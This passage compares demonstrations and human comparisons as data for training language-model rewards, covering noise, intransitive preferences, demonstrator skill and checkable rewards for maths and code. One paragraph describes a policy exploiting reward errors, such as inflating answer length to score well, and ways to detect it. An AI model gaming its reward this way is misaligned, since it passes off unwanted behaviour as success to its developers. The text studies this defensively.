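Sun and van der Schaar have argued for both kinds of data. In their 2024 paper, they object that comparisons are noisy and expensive, rely on assumptions such as the Bradley–Terry model, and may require showing private data to outsiders. Demonstrations often exist already, for example in hospital records and customer support conversations. But in their 2025 survey, they accept that asking users to write ideal answers is too expensive and demanding at scale, and that people are often better at choosing between answers than at writing them. The October 2026 review also describes demonstrations as typically the more expensive kind. These positions are compatible because the cost of demonstrations depends on whether they already exist.

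The 2024 paper's claim that demonstrations are always higher quality and less noisy than comparisons is too strong. Comparisons are noisy partly because both answers usually come from the same model and differ little. But badly written demonstrations also add noise, and errors that demonstrators share don't average out. For noisy comparisons, the 2025 survey suggests training a classifier that treats every preferred answer as good and every rejected one as bad, which in effect turns comparisons into two-grade ratings. The survey reports that this often works better than the Bradley–Terry model when labels are noisy or ambiguous.

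Combining comparisons from several people can create contradictions even if nobody makes a mistake. In an example from the October 2026 review, three people rank three answers differently. Two prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score. Learning the probability of each preference directly, without assigning scores, avoids this problem. On a summarisation task, a model trained this way won 59.8% of comparisons against one trained by ordinary RLHF, though the training is harder to keep stable.

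A person's limited skill is a bigger problem for demonstrations than for judgements. A model trained with SFT can't be expected to do much better than the answers it copies, while a person can recognise a good answer that they could not have written. IRL might produce a policy that outperforms the demonstrator if the reward captures what the demonstrator was aiming for. But the method that scores each demonstration above the policy's own answer assumes that the demonstration is better. Once the policy overtakes the demonstrator, many of these artificial labels are wrong, and the reward starts to penalise improvements.

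The experiments so far hardly test this. In *Beyond Imitation*, PARED and the test on UltraChat, most or all of the demonstrations came from other language models, often much stronger than the one being trained. This is a cheap way to improve a small model, but the developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to copy. The models that learned from these demonstrations had at most 8 billion parameters, so there is little evidence about larger ones.

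Demonstrations have an advantage when the policy exploits errors in its reward. If a policy starts producing long answers because they score well, a classifier that is repeatedly retrained can learn that long answers are typical of the policy and stop rewarding them, without new human labels. Correcting a reward trained on comparisons requires someone to judge the new behaviour. Retraining the classifier works only if it can distinguish the policy's answers from the demonstrations, and PARED's classifier uses only eight features. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the reward to a few features doesn't prevent exploitation, though it makes the exploited feature easier to identify.

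For some tasks, a program can supply the main reward in place of demonstrations or human ratings, by checking the answer to a mathematics problem or running tests on code. This amounts to automatically rating a single trajectory. A reproduction of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gave 2 points for a correct answer, −1.5 for a wrong one and −2 for a missing one, plus or minus 1 for the format. In the original project, training only on checkable rewards produced a model that mixed languages in its answers, so the developers added demonstrations and comparisons in later stages. Wiliński and colleagues describe a 2026 method, VARL, that combines checkable rewards with a classifier trained on demonstrations, to preserve qualities that the checking program can't measure and make the program harder to exploit.
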